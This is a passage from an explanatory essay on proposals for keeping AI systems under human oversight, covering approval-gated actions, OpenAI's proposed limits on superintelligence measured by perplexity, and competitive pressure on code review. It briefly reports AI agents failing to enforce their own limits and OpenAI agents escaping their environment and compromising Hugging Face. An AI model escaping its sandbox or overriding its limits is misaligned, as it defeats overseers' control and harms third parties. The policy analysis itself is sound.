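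An AI can also fail to enforce its own limits, as Operator and Replit's agent both did. Software that blocks an action until someone approves it would be more dependable, at least for actions that a program can recognise in advance.

Schulman called the proposal "deeply flawed" and expected a lot of pressure to remove the limit because it slows things down. He was more worried that regulators would use the limit to protect jobs, and gave the example of New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. The talk doesn't explain how to stop a rival from selling an AI without the limit.

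OpenAI's more recent proposal aims to address that problem. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

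OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity doesn't measure what a model is permitted to do, so two companies could use the same model, one with a person approving every payment and the other with no checks, and both would comply. The proposal might keep AI within the range people can oversee, but it wouldn't require anyone to oversee it.

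Much like the competitiveness objection, OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will be left behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It had reported an earlier pause in August. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) linked a pause in part of OpenAI's development to an incident that month, in which its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

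These pauses show that a leading company can stop on its own for a while, but it is less clear whether it could do so for long. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Such an adjustment would be roughly what the objection predicts.

The proposal also leaves out most of what would make an agreement work. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also has an interest in the proposal, since limits on the most capable models would restrain its closest rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that sets out the proposal, OpenAI still praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing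 a concentration of power.

Neither proposal deals with code review, the form of oversight under the most competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat payments cautiously without any agreement, because confirming a purchase takes almost no time. An agreement would make more difference to code review, where keeping human coverage steady might have reduced one company's output by about a quarter. But a company would also gain more by breaking that agreement, and outsiders would struggle to detect the breach, because GitHub records careless and careful approvals the same way.
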